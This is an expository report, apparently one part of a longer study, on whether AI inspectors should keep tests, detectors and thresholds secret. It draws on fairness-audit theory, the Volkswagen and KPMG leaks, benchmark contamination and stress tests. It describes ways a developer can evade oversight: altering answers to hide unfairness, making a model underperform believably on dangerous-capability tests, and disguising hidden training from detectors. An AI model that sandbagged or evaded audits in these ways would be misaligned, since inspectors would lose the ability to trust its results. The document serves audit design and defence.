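The theorem does not hold if the developer does not know $\mathcal{H}_a$. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore give the inspector a private set of inputs and correct answers, or labels, that it collected itself. The developer sees the inputs when the inspector sends them but never sees the labels. The developer's best plan is to make the smallest change to its real answers that removes the gap and hope the result is still believable.

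The researchers treat a list of $n$ answers as a point in $n$-dimensional space. The inspector's labels are one such point, and the believable answers fill a ball around it with radius $\tau$, the tolerance for error. The compliant answers form a flat surface at a distance $\delta$ from the labels. The developer replaces its real answers with the point on that surface nearest to them, and the inspector catches it if that point lies outside the ball.

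For example, a lender scores applicants from 0 to 1, and the inspector has labels for three of them. The applicant from group A should get 1, and the two from group B should get 0. Equal treatment means A's score must match the average of the other two. The compliant scores closest to the labels are one third for everybody, at a distance of $\delta = 0.82$. Suppose the tolerance is $\tau = 1$, equivalent to one completely wrong answer.

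A lender whose real scores match the labels exactly would report a third for each applicant and pass the audit, because those scores are 0.82 away from the labels and the tolerance is 1. Another lender's real scores are 1, 0.8 and 0, which are believable because they are 0.8 away from the labels. The nearest compliant scores are 0.6, 1 and 0.2, but these are 1.10 away, so the inspector catches the manipulation. This lender's own errors had already used up much of the tolerance, and adjusting its scores for fairness took it over the limit.

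To get an overall probability, the researchers assume that the developer's real answers are equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. If $r = \delta/\tau$ is the distance as a share of the tolerance, the chance of detection is

$$P = \frac{\int_0^{r}(1-t^2)^{m}\,dt \;-\; r\,(1-r^2)^{m}}{\int_0^{1}(1-t^2)^{m}\,dt}, \qquad m=\frac{n-1}{2}.$$

(The published theorem, written in terms of angles, in effect adds the second term in the numerator, but the volumes calculated in its proof show that the term should be subtracted.) For three queries the formula reduces to $(\delta/\tau)^3$, which gives a 54% chance of detection in the loan example. If the inspector tolerated the equivalent of two wrong answers, so that $\tau = 1.41$, the chance would fall to 19%.

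If the inspector's own labels have no gap, $\delta = 0$ and the chance of detection is zero. The compliant surface runs through the centre of the ball, so moving to it never takes the developer further from the labels. If $\delta = \tau$, the surface only touches the ball and detection is certain. But hardly any believable answers then comply with the rule, so an honest and fair developer would look like a liar too. The formula leaves out this risk because the researchers assume that the inspector finds every honest model believable.

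The chance of detection rises with the number of queries, but mostly because of the assumption about where the developer's answers lie. When $\delta$ is half of $\tau$, the chance is 12.5% with 3 queries, 51% with 9 and 93% with 25. In 25 dimensions, about 93% of a ball's volume is in the outermost tenth of its radius, so the formula treats nearly every developer's model as only just believable. A developer with a more accurate model, whose real answers are within $0.87\tau$ of the labels, always escapes detection at this value of $\delta$, however many questions the inspector asks.

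### How much unfairness stayed hidden

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the idea on two public datasets. Two types of model used census data from Minnesota to predict whether a person had a job, with race as the protected attribute. A small neural network used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to predict attributes such as whether the person was smiling, with gender as the protected attribute. The simulated developer knew all the questions and the fairness measure but not the inspector's labels. It adjusted its answers with four standard methods for making models fairer.

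The developer could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, which in most cases was all of its unfairness. The researchers then set the tolerance at the error rate of the best model they had trained for each task and increased the number of queries from 100 to 5,000. They report the largest gap that escaped detection for each number of queries. This gap shrank to zero for the smiling task, but some unfairness stayed hidden even with thousands of queries for the other CelebA attribute and for the employment data with either type of model.

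The difference probably comes from how predictable the tasks are. It is easy to see whether a person in a photograph is smiling, so good models closely match the labels and the inspector can set a tight tolerance. Age, race and gender are much weaker predictors of whether somebody has a job. Even honest models make many mistakes on that task, so the inspector has to tolerate them, and a dishonest developer can pass off its changes as ordinary mistakes. The inspector can measure the error rate more precisely by asking more questions, but that does not make honest models more accurate.

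### From fairness audits to inspections of AI training

The proof of the theorem does not depend on fairness, so $\mathcal{F}$ could instead be the set of models that score below some limit on a test of biological weapons knowledge, and $\mathcal{H}_a$ the scores that an inspector would expect given a model's size and its results on other tests. A developer who knew these expectations could make the model underperform by a believable amount. An inspector should therefore protect its forecast of the score as carefully as the test questions.

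Private labels are less useful in tests for dangerous capabilities than in fairness audits. In a fairness audit, following the rule makes the developer's answers less accurate, and the inspector can use the labels to detect the errors. Wrong answers satisfy the rule in a dangerous-capability test, so a model that gets a hidden chemistry question wrong appears both compliant and honest unless the inspector has other evidence that it can answer correctly, such as its performance on closely related questions. Labels are also harder to define for long written answers or for work that an AI agent does over many hours.

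Inspections of training can use evidence besides answers. In the scheme from *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), the developer commits to its training data and weights, proves that training on that data produced those weights, and then runs the inspector's check on both. This would prevent the developer from substituting another model, but a developer who knew the test could still have trained for it. If the inspector uses its own power meter, the theorem still applies in that some believable and compliant power trace exists, but producing that trace can slow training considerably.

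This suggests another way to escape the theorem, which is to publish a test that a developer can pass only by complying. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) studies audits of online platforms in which the inspector announces the procedure, the scoring rule and the threshold, and the platform then responds as it likes. The aim is to find measures of harm whose guarantees hold whatever the platform recommends.

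## Should detection methods be secret at all?

If every rule came with a test that only a compliant developer could pass, inspectors could publish all their methods. Few tests of AI models or AI training meet that standard. Keeping a particular method secret is justified only if three things are true: a developer who knows the method can pass without complying, the inspector can keep it secret for as long as necessary, and secrecy does less harm than evasion would.

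### Can a developer who knows the method pass without complying?

The best-documented example comes from cars. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested new cars by a published laboratory procedure. On September 18, 2015, it accused Volkswagen of violating the Clean Air Act. Bucknall and colleagues quote its notice of violation, which alleged that software in some diesel models detected a test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. These inputs closely matched the published procedure. The software turned the emission controls fully on during a test and weakened them at other times. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, which puts the eventual number of vehicles involved at about 590,000.

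Bucknall and colleagues suggest that Volkswagen could not have written such precise software without knowing the test's parameters in detail. That is plausible, but cruder software would have needed less knowledge to cheat. It could have detected a test by checking whether the steering wheel stayed still, because a car on laboratory rollers doesn't need to be steered, whatever speeds the test calls for. An inspector who hides only the details of a test may still reveal that a test is under way.

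The EPA responded by keeping its new tests secret. A week after the notice, Bunker (2015), in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, told carmakers to expect tests beyond the standard ones. The only limit given in the letter was that the agency would use driving cycles and conditions that a car might reasonably meet in normal use. The letter also reminded carmakers that they had to supply production vehicles on request, which makes it harder to prepare a special car for the test. Chris Grundler, who ran the agency's transportation office, would not describe the new tests. "They don't need to know," he said of the carmakers, as Cook (2015) reported in *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*.

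The agency then tested every 2015 and 2016 light-duty diesel model on sale in the United States. According to its announcement, which ScienceBlog reposted, this testing led directly to a second notice of violation on November 2, for cars with larger engines. Volkswagen later admitted that all its American diesels with engines of that size had contained a cheating device since 2009. The new tests detected the device within 38 days, after the standard test had missed it for years.

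This is good evidence for using tests a manufacturer has not seen in advance, but weaker evidence for keeping them secret afterwards. The cars were already on sale, so they would probably have failed even if the EPA had published the new tests on the day it started using them. Continued secrecy matters for the next generation of cars, because a manufacturer could adapt their software to any test it knew about.

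Opponents of secrecy can also point out that researchers at West Virginia University made the original discovery by measuring emissions on the road, not by using a secret test (Krisher and Daly 2015). Road tests measure the pollution that the law is meant to limit, so a carmaker can hardly pass them without making cleaner cars. On this view, a test that stops working once people know about it is a bad test, and the inspector should replace it with one that still works. Some detectors of hidden training come close to this ideal, because a developer needs a lot of extra computing to disguise the training from them.

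But AI inspectors often have no equivalent of a test on the open road. Nobody can wait to see whether a released model helps someone build a biological weapon, so the inspector has to represent a whole field with a few hundred questions, and a developer who knows them can prepare the model for those alone. Detectors also vary in how well they work once disclosed, and one in the earlier experiments caught only 6% of the best-disguised training when the evader had access to its internals. Secrecy therefore matters for question sets and for detectors like that one.

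### Can the inspector keep the secret long enough?

Peter Swire, an American law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief adviser on privacy, tried to reconcile two opposing slogans. Computer scientists say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, argues that the answer depends on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, for instance by teaching them to fix a flaw. The two questions give four cases:

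| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

In an inspection, the attacker is a developer trying to evade the rules and the defenders are the inspectors. Swire thinks disclosure helps defenders most when a system has many users whom nobody can warn privately or order to install a fix. A treaty body with a few dozen inspectors can warn them privately and order them to install a fix, so it is closer to the military case. If hundreds of independent evaluators used the same detector, the body would find it harder to share improvements without developers learning about them too.

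How long a secret stays useful depends on what attackers learn each time they try. Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, in an earlier draft, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who survives or watches will walk around it next time and can tell others where it is. The owner can dig several pits, or replace old ones at unpredictable intervals, so that every attack is like a first attack. A hidden camera stays secret longer because a trespasser can walk past it many times without noticing it, though trespassers may learn of it if the owner publishes the pictures.

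Test questions are like the pits, because each one may be worthless once the developer has seen it. Choosing at random what to check is like moving the pits between attacks, since knowing last month's choice does not help the developer this month. A detector clamped to a power cable is more like the camera, because the developer can run hundreds of jobs without learning how the detector scored them. Every verdict still gives the developer some information, as the published pictures would. In a comment on Shostack's security blog, Swire called surveillance the one clear area where everything depends on keeping sources and methods secret.

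The main objection is that attackers can often try as many times as they like. Swire himself says that this makes secrecy weak for firewalls, mass-market software and encryption. The security specialist Dave Aitel argued on a mailing list that anyone with a copy of a program can attack it repeatedly. Swire replied that an attacker may not have continuous access to a program that runs on someone else's system (exchange preserved in Aitel, 2004).

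The reply works well for inspections if the inspector's software stays on the inspector's machines. A developer then gets perhaps one verdict per inspection, and each failed attempt at evasion risks a penalty. A stolen copy of the software removes this protection, and long use weakens it. When a detector monitors many sites for years, developers could compare its many verdicts or hire the inspector's former staff.

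The premise is easy to accept for a random choice of what to check, because that choice only needs to stay secret briefly, but hard to accept for a list of dangerous biological sequences, because the inspector cannot replace the list if it leaks.

Attackers use what defenders publish. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on software flaws that became fully public with attacks on flaws whose details reached fewer people. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack after someone reported the flaw. An inspector that knows a detector has been exposed has an advantage over software owners, because it can withdraw the detector at once, whereas thousands of separate owners each have to install a fix.

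### Does secrecy do less harm than evasion?

Critics of secrecy worry that it keeps outsiders from finding errors. The cryptographer Schneier (2003) argued that public scrutiny is the only reliable way to improve security. He was writing about a flaw in master-key locks that had been known for a century. Locksmiths knew about the flaw but kept selling the locks because most customers did not understand the risk. Swire adds in a draft that government agencies have strong incentives to keep more secret than is good for society, because no competitor can take their business by doing better.

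Tests of AI contain plenty of errors for outsiders to find. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reports that the company found wrongly labelled and unanswerable questions in MMLU, a public test of general knowledge, and bugs in another public collection of tests. More worryingly, some of its models scored zero on a test for social bias, which meant no measurable bias. Staff took this as progress until one of the test's creators, who worked at the company, asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and it turned out that they weren't. A secret test with the same weakness could have kept passing useless models unless someone who understood the test looked at the answers.

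An inspector can keep its methods secret from the developer and still show them to others. Bucknall and colleagues propose that an accreditation body could assess evaluators, and that inspectors could match the level of secrecy to the subject, with more openness where national security is not at stake. A small panel of reviewers will miss some errors that the public would catch, and each extra reviewer could leak the methods. An inspector can partly make up for the missed errors by publishing detectors and test questions it no longer uses, so that outsiders can find mistakes and reopen past verdicts.

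Secrecy also raises a question of fairness to the developer, which may be penalized because of a detection method it cannot examine. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) addresses a similar conflict, in which a public agency wants to use a language model to help score grant applications. Applicants who knew the scoring rules could tailor their applications to the model and neglect the science, but those who are rejected still deserve a way to check the process.

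Bicakci proposes running the model in a secure enclave and creating a signed record for each application. The record contains fingerprints of the original file, of the cleaned-up text given to the model, and of the model and its scoring rules, along with the time and the result. An appeals board could use it to confirm that the agency applied the declared rules to the unaltered application, without showing applicants the rules. Bicakci states that the record does not prove that the decision was fair or correct. Similarly, if a developer were accused of hidden training, a record could show that the inspector used the approved detector, but an independent expert would still need to check whether the alarm was false.

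Secrecy can also weaken deterrence, because developers aren't deterred by a monitor they don't know about. The inspector can solve most of this problem by announcing that the monitor exists but keeping how it works secret, as the EPA did. A developer may still doubt a capability it has never seen demonstrated, so publishing some past detections probably helps, though it reveals a little about the method.

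Finally, an inspector that keeps its methods secret loses the developer's help. In 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, audited one of Anthropic's models for dangerous capabilities such as the ability to copy itself. After reading the report, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Getting a model to perform near its limits is difficult, and most of the people who are good at it work for AI companies. Stanford researchers also ran a public set of tests on Anthropic's models, but did not use the text format the models were trained on. Anthropic thought the results were misleading, and it could explain why only because it knew how the researchers had prompted the models.

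Bucknall and colleagues answer that developers could instead give evaluators more access to the model and more information about it. The evaluators might have to rediscover things the developer already knows, but they would stay more independent. Developers can share much of the useful information without seeing any test questions, such as which text format to use and how to adjust the model for a new kind of task. That would probably have been enough to fix the format problem, though perhaps not to give the 2023 auditors all the help Anthropic had in mind. Anthropic wanted the audit to find more, but another developer could use the same knowledge to make an audit find less.

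### What economic models say about announcing a test

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, a 2006 paper by the economist Edward Lazear, studies the value of announcing a test. Police with few patrol cars can hide them, so that drivers worry a little everywhere, or announce their locations, so that drivers slow down there. Teachers face the same choice when they decide whether to tell students what an exam will cover.

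Suppose a developer has $n$ data centres and the inspector can visit $k$ of them. A hidden training run at any one site is worth $g$ to the developer, and the penalty for each run that the inspector finds is $F$. If the inspector chooses sites at random and keeps the choice secret, the developer complies everywhere when

$$\frac{k}{n}F > g.$$

Suppose there are ten sites, the developer gains $g$ = \$10 million by cheating at each one, and the penalty for being caught at a site is $F$ = \$40 million. With three secret visits, the expected penalty at each site is \$12 million, which exceeds the gain, so the developer complies at all ten. If the inspector announced the three sites, the developer would comply only at those three. With two secret visits, the expected penalty falls to \$8 million and the developer cheats everywhere. Announcing the two sites would then deter more cheating, because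 the developer would comply at both.

The switch between two visits and three is sudden because the example assumes that every hidden run is worth the same. If the gains varied, it would be gradual. The example also counts only deterrence, but the two secret visits would still catch two hidden runs, and an inspector might value that evidence more than compliance at two announced sites. A larger penalty would help more than either policy. At \$60 million, two secret visits would be enough to deter cheating at all ten sites.

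Secrecy can also deter lawful work. Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams examine this in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, a 2023 paper about the models that regulators use to judge whether banks could survive a recession. Banks can game a model they know by taking risks that it underestimates, but if the regulator hides the model, they may avoid socially valuable investments for fear of failing the test. The regulator can correct for this by making the test easier, but Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure may still be best, for example when banks have a strong appetite for risk or when a shortage of capital would not be very costly.

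The developer in the example might be considering a lawful training run worth \$6 million. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the secret detector will wrongly flag the run, leading to the \$40 million penalty. The expected loss is \$8 million, so it cancels the run. If the inspector raised the threshold until the chance of a false accusation was 10%, the expected loss would be \$4 million and the run would go ahead, but the detector would miss more hidden training. Publishing the detector would let the developer check for itself whether the lawful run would be flagged, but it would also let the developer check disguised runs in the same way.

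Hiding a decision rule can make the decisions less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues, 2021) studies people who want a favourable decision, such as a loan, and change their applications to suit a rule that they can only guess from examples. It defines the "price of opacity" as the increase in the error rate when the rule is hidden, and gives conditions under which this increase is above zero. This can happen when a lender sets a high bar because it expects applicants to adjust. Qualified applicants could clear the bar if they knew it, but some guess wrong and are rejected. A secret detection threshold could cause the same problem if the inspector sets it assuming that honest developers know how to stay clear of it.

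### The Federal Reserve opens its stress tests

The US Federal Reserve has been moving in the opposite direction from the EPA, toward disclosure. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators introduced stress tests to estimate how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. The result affects how much capital (owners' money that can absorb losses) the bank has to hold. For years the Fed did not fully reveal the models behind these estimates.

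In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would revise its stress tests. Banking groups sued it the same month, complaining that opaque models produced volatile results (Hintze, 2026). In October 2025 the Fed asked the public to comment on its models, on how it designs the imaginary recessions, and on the ones it planned to use in 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2025). It proposed publishing the models' equations, variables and assumptions, with the reasons for them (FindKnowDo, *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*).

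On September 30, 2026, the Fed's board voted six to one to approve the final rules for its stress test reforms (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Bao (2026) describes the changes in *Fed Approves Stress-Test Reform 6 to 1*, a Chinese-language report. The Fed will ask for public comment every year on its scenarios and on any major changes to its models. It will also average each bank's results over two years, starting in 2028 so that the average includes only results from models that have been through public comment. The Fed expects the changes to make capital requirements about half as volatile from year to year without changing their overall level much.

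Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argued that openness would give the public more confidence that capital requirements match the risks banks take. Banking groups said public comment would make the tests more accurate and help banks plan. Michael Barr, who cast the only vote against the changes, warned that they would seriously weaken the tests and the banks' ability to withstand a crisis. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the think tank Better Markets, thought the tests had lost too much substance to be used for setting capital requirements. He wanted supervisors to use them flexibly instead, to look for weaknesses and challenge the banks' assumptions.

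The Fed could have averaged the results to reduce volatility and kept the models secret, so volatility alone doesn't justify publishing them. The arguments about accuracy and planning are stronger reasons for openness. It is too early to tell whether banks will game the published models. In the June 2026 test, the largest banks' total capital fell by less than in any test since a reform in 2020, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*. Healthier banks or a milder scenario could also explain this, and the Fed had already decided to leave each bank's capital buffer unchanged that year.

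The Fed's stress-test models help decide what a bank has to do, so a bank that cannot see them does not fully know its own obligations. Most AI detectors, such as those for hidden training, only check whether the developer has obeyed a rule that is already public. The Fed's reasons for openness therefore apply less to these detectors than to a secret test whose score decides whether a developer may release a model. A developer facing such a test should at least know which capabilities it measures and what score would block the release.

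### What each argument implies for the four kinds of secret

The arguments support different policies for test data, detector designs, thresholds and the choice of what to check:

| Argument | Test data | Detector design | Threshold | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge allows evasion | Keep secret | Keep secret if disguise is cheap | Keep secret | Keep secret until records are fixed |
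| Repeated use reveals secrets | Replace exposed questions | Limit the detail in verdicts | Expect gradual leaks | Choose again each time |
| Secrecy hides errors | Publish retired questions | Use outside reviewers | Publish the false-alarm rate | Publish the selection method |
| Developers deserve fairness | Publish topics and pass mark | Allow independent appeals | Use one setting for similar cases | Show that the choice was random |
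| Deterrence needs publicity | Announce that tests will happen | Announce the monitoring | Publish the penalty instead | Announce sites if visits are too few |
| Developers can help | Share formats and sample questions | Ask about lawful workloads | Ask for calibration recordings | No help needed |

For test data, the evasion argument is strong, and an inspector can address most of the other arguments without showing live questions. Lists of banned data are a harder case because a developer has to know what kind of material to remove, so the inspector must publish the category even if it hides the individual items.

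Detector designs are the most disputed case. If disguising training is expensive even for a developer that knows the design, the inspector loses little by publishing it and lets many more people look for errors. If a disguise is cheap, the inspector has good reason to hide the design from developers but should still show it to outside experts. Hiding a design that nobody has tried to break is risky in either case, because the inspector will not know how expensive a disguise is.

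A secret threshold adds some protection, but the inspector should not depend on it, because the developer can gradually work out the threshold from verdicts and its own recordings. The inspector should disclose the false-alarm rate, since developers need it to judge whether their lawful work is safe from being flagged, and they could learn little from the rate alone about how much hidden training would escape detection.

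The case for secrecy is strongest for the choice of what to check. The objections are also weakest there, because the secrecy is brief and the inspector can explain afterwards how it made the selection. The one clear exception, from Lazear's model, is when the inspector makes so few visits, or the penalties are so small, that a secret choice would not deter anyone.

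## How test questions reach the developer, and how a leak is noticed

In an ordinary test, the developer receives a copy of each question as soon as the inspector uses it. Whether the question stays secret then depends on what the developer does with that copy.

### Questions sent through the developer's interface

Test questions can leak by accident. A company may keep records of the requests its model receives, for example to investigate abuse, and a team that later builds training data from those records could include the inspector's questions without recognising them. Trask and colleagues consider accidental contamination a serious problem in its own right, and doubt that contracts and zero-logging policies alone can prevent it. People who sincerely promise not to log requests may not know about every backup or debugging tool that stores a copy.

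The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, wants firmer protection for its tests. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute took its present name in February 2025, gives non-logging guarantees as an example of what evaluators need. The institute also wanted to work out with companies how much to tell them, so that they would trust its results and fix the problems it found without learning its full method. These aims conflict, because a developer can hardly fix a fault it has not seen, and showing it the fault may make a test question unusable in future. As a partial solution, the institute could show developers only examples of the tasks it uses to tune its prompts and tools, which it already keeps separate from the tasks that produce the final score.

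The makers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles, assume that questions may leak, so they divide their puzzles into public, semi-private and private sets. Anyone can see the public set. The makers do not publish the semi-private set, but they send it to commercial models through the developers' interfaces and acknowledge that it "suffers from a risk of leakage". They do not send the private set through those interfaces. Bucknall and colleagues explain that this is why OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the semi-private set.

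The division accurately reflects how far each set can be trusted, but it means that the best-protected puzzles never test the leading proprietary models, which matter most to an inspector of frontier AI. Secure enclaves could remove this trade-off by running the test while keeping the questions secret from the developer and the model secret from the inspector.

### A test-maker paid by the developer

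Sometimes the developer receives the questions under a contract. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of original and very hard mathematics problems. Existing models solved less than 2% of them, but OpenAI's o3 scored just over 25% when the company unveiled it the following month. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that Epoch could not disclose this until the day OpenAI unveiled o3. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

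According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had the questions and solutions for all except a hold-out set of 50. Epoch was still finalising that set, and OpenAI would receive its questions but not its solutions. An Epoch director had earlier described the set as "unseen-by-OpenAI", which overstated its secrecy because OpenAI would see the questions.

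The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* includes Epoch's statement that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. None of these accounts shows that OpenAI broke the agreement, but an outsider could not have checked whether it did. Even a developer that kept such a promise could use the test to choose which version of a model to release.

The secrecy about the contract did separate harm, because readers of the o3 score did not know about OpenAI's access and so could not take it into account. An inspector can publish who paid for a test and who has seen which parts of it without revealing any questions.

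Epoch later added 48 harder problems, called Tier 4. It gave OpenAI 28 of them with their solutions and kept the questions and answers of the other 20 to itself. Those 20 questions still reached OpenAI's computers during testing. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes testing GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website after Epoch's usual connection kept timing out. The model solved ten of the 20 problems, so if OpenAI kept a record of those sessions, the record contained the questions and ten correct answers. These problems are better protected than the other 28, but they no longer count as a reserve set.

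### Copies on the internet

Test questions built from public material can reach a model without anyone giving them to the developer. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, contains 500 programming tasks. In each one, the model has to fix a bug described in a real report from one of 12 open-source projects. The programmers who fixed these bugs had posted their fixes online, where companies collect training data.

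OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used its model GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the correct repair for each task and up to 15 turns to find out what the other model had memorized. All three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did both when given only the task's identification number.

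The benchmark also had faulty tests. OpenAI asked experienced programmers to examine 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and they found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. Some tests required a detail that was missing from the task description, such as the name of a new function, and so rejected correct repairs. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

These faults made the leak more useful. A skilled programmer could not guess the name of the function, but a model trained on the original repair might reproduce it. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, were faulty, so a model that had not been trained on the repairs might have had difficulty scoring much above 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so further gains could have come from memorized repairs as easily as from better programming.

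OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. When it questioned models about that benchmark, it found fewer and milder signs of contamination, and no model recited a complete fix. OpenAI also called for more tests that experts write privately. Private tests are safer for an inspector, because a test made from public material is exposed before anyone uses it.

A model that can search the internet may be able to find an answer it was not trained on. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how Epoch, in its own runs of the benchmark, cuts off network access and deletes each project's later history, which contains the human repair. Older published work can also help a model answer a new question. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem no model had solved before, apparently with help from a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the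 intended work. The problem's author had not known about the paper.

Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. Developers have since replaced those models, so the figure is not an estimate for current ones.

### Staff who change sides

A leak from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the United States is better documented than any leak from an AI inspector. The PCAOB inspects firms that audit listed companies. It selects some of each firm's audits, keeps the selection secret until it notifies the firm, and then examines the working papers. In its 2013 inspections, it found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it examined.

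KPMG then hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected the firm. Before leaving the PCAOB in April 2015, Sweet copied the list of KPMG audits it planned to inspect that year, the focus of each inspection and the criteria for choosing the audits, according to *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), a Securities and Exchange Commission order whose facts KPMG admitted. His new superiors at KPMG had the list within weeks.

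The 2015 list was less useful than it might have been, because KPMG had already locked the papers for all but two of the audits. It helped partners prepare their answers to the inspectors, but the SEC found no sign that anyone changed the papers. The selection criteria went to a consultant KPMG was paying to predict the inspectors' 2016 choices.

Sweet's friend Cynthia Holder also still worked at the PCAOB. On May 11, 2015, he told her he would hand-deliver her CV to his boss. The next day he asked her for a confidential document, and she sent it. KPMG hired her that summer. In March 2016, another PCAOB inspector, Jeffrey Wada, who was angry about missing a promotion, telephoned Holder and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients that the board planned to inspect. The SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* adds that Wada was looking for a job at KPMG.

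This time the papers were still open, because the rules gave KPMG 45 days after issuing its audit reports to assemble the final files. Senior staff arranged a further review of the papers for seven banks on the list, and the audit teams revised them. To hide the purpose, one partner told colleagues that the review covered all 35 banks in a routine monitoring programme. The inspectors then found no fault with the firm's work on general allowances for loan losses, which they had often criticised before. They picked out two of the seven audits as unusually good work that they wanted to understand.

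The 2015 and 2016 lists contained the same kind of information, but only the 2016 list let KPMG alter the evidence. KPMG has since shortened the 45 days to two business days. AI inspections run the same risk until the developer has committed to its records.

The PCAOB learned of the leak from the firm itself, not from its inspection results. In February 2017, Wada passed on what seemed to be the final list for that year, with 47 names, and a senior partner called it "too good not to use". Sweet warned one of the partners whose audits were on it, and she suspected where the warning came from. Her concerns reached the firm's management, which told the PCAOB. The board then inspected audits of ten other banks to replace the exposed audits for 2016 and found deficiencies in six of them, all concerning loan losses. The ten replacements served as a reserve set, but the board turned to them only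 after it knew about the leak.

KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered widespread cheating on its internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). Convictions in the related criminal cases were later overturned. In 2019, a jury convicted Wada and a KPMG executive of wire fraud, on the theory that the confidential information was the regulator's property. The government conceded that its evidence was insufficient after an appeal court ruled in another case that similar information was not property, according to the Auditor Liability Bulletin's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023). Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* reports that Holder and three people who had pleaded guilty also had their convictions overturned.

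The legal question may still be open. Donna Nagy argued on a Columbia Law School blog in 2025 that a more recent Supreme Court decision confirms that confidential government information is property. A law creating an AI inspectorate could avoid the dispute by making it an offence to disclose test questions or inspection plans.

AI inspectors face the same temptation, since the companies they inspect are also the most likely employers of people with their skills. The UK institute gives access to sensitive material only to named groups who need it, and uses code names for each company and each round of testing. Precautions like these limit what one departing employee can take. Random selection also limits the damage from some leaks. The PCAOB (2021) selects some audits at random to be less predictable, and a firm that learned its selection criteria could not foresee those audits unless it had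 a copy of the finished list.

### How far a leak raises scores

Researchers can measure the effect of a leak by causing one deliberately. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of language models on web text that included between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a collection of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The largest model had 344 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

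Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test scored about as badly as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of its training data, far more than an inspector would expect from a single logged test session. The models had learned no mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero at every level of contamination.

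A leak can leave a trace long before it raises the score. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the exact words of the solutions. For each number of copies $R$, they fitted a curve to the loss as the amount of computation $C$ used in training increased:

$$\mathcal{L}(C,R) = E(R) + C_0(R)\,C^{-\alpha(R)}$$

The second term shrinks as computation grows, so $E(R)$ is the lowest loss the model could reach on that mix of data. With no copies, $E$ was 3.594, equivalent to giving each correct word or word fragment a probability of about 3%. With 316 copies, $E$ was 0.0347, or about 97%. With just one copy, almost all the models had losses below 3.594, which would never happen with uncontaminated training if the curve holds.

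That last result depends on extending a curve fitted to five small models, and the researchers note that it may conflict with earlier work in which a single exposure left little trace. If it holds for large models, an inspector who can see a model's probabilities could detect a leak that the score would not reveal. Developers often withhold these probabilities, partly because outsiders can use them to infer hidden features of the model.

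A leak early in training may be harder to find in the finished model, because later training can weaken the evidence. Adding fresh text diluted the leaked copies, and training on MATH's official practice problems made heavily contaminated models partly forget the test solutions, so they became worse at predicting them.

A model's scores at different temperatures can also show that it is reciting. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. When the researchers raised it from 0 to 1, the scores of lightly contaminated models roughly halved, but those of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40. A recited solution can fail after one wrong word, and a longer solution has more chances to go wrong. It is unclear how well this check works on a frontier model, which can solve many such problems without reciting and may recover from a wrong word.

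### Marks that show a model has seen the test

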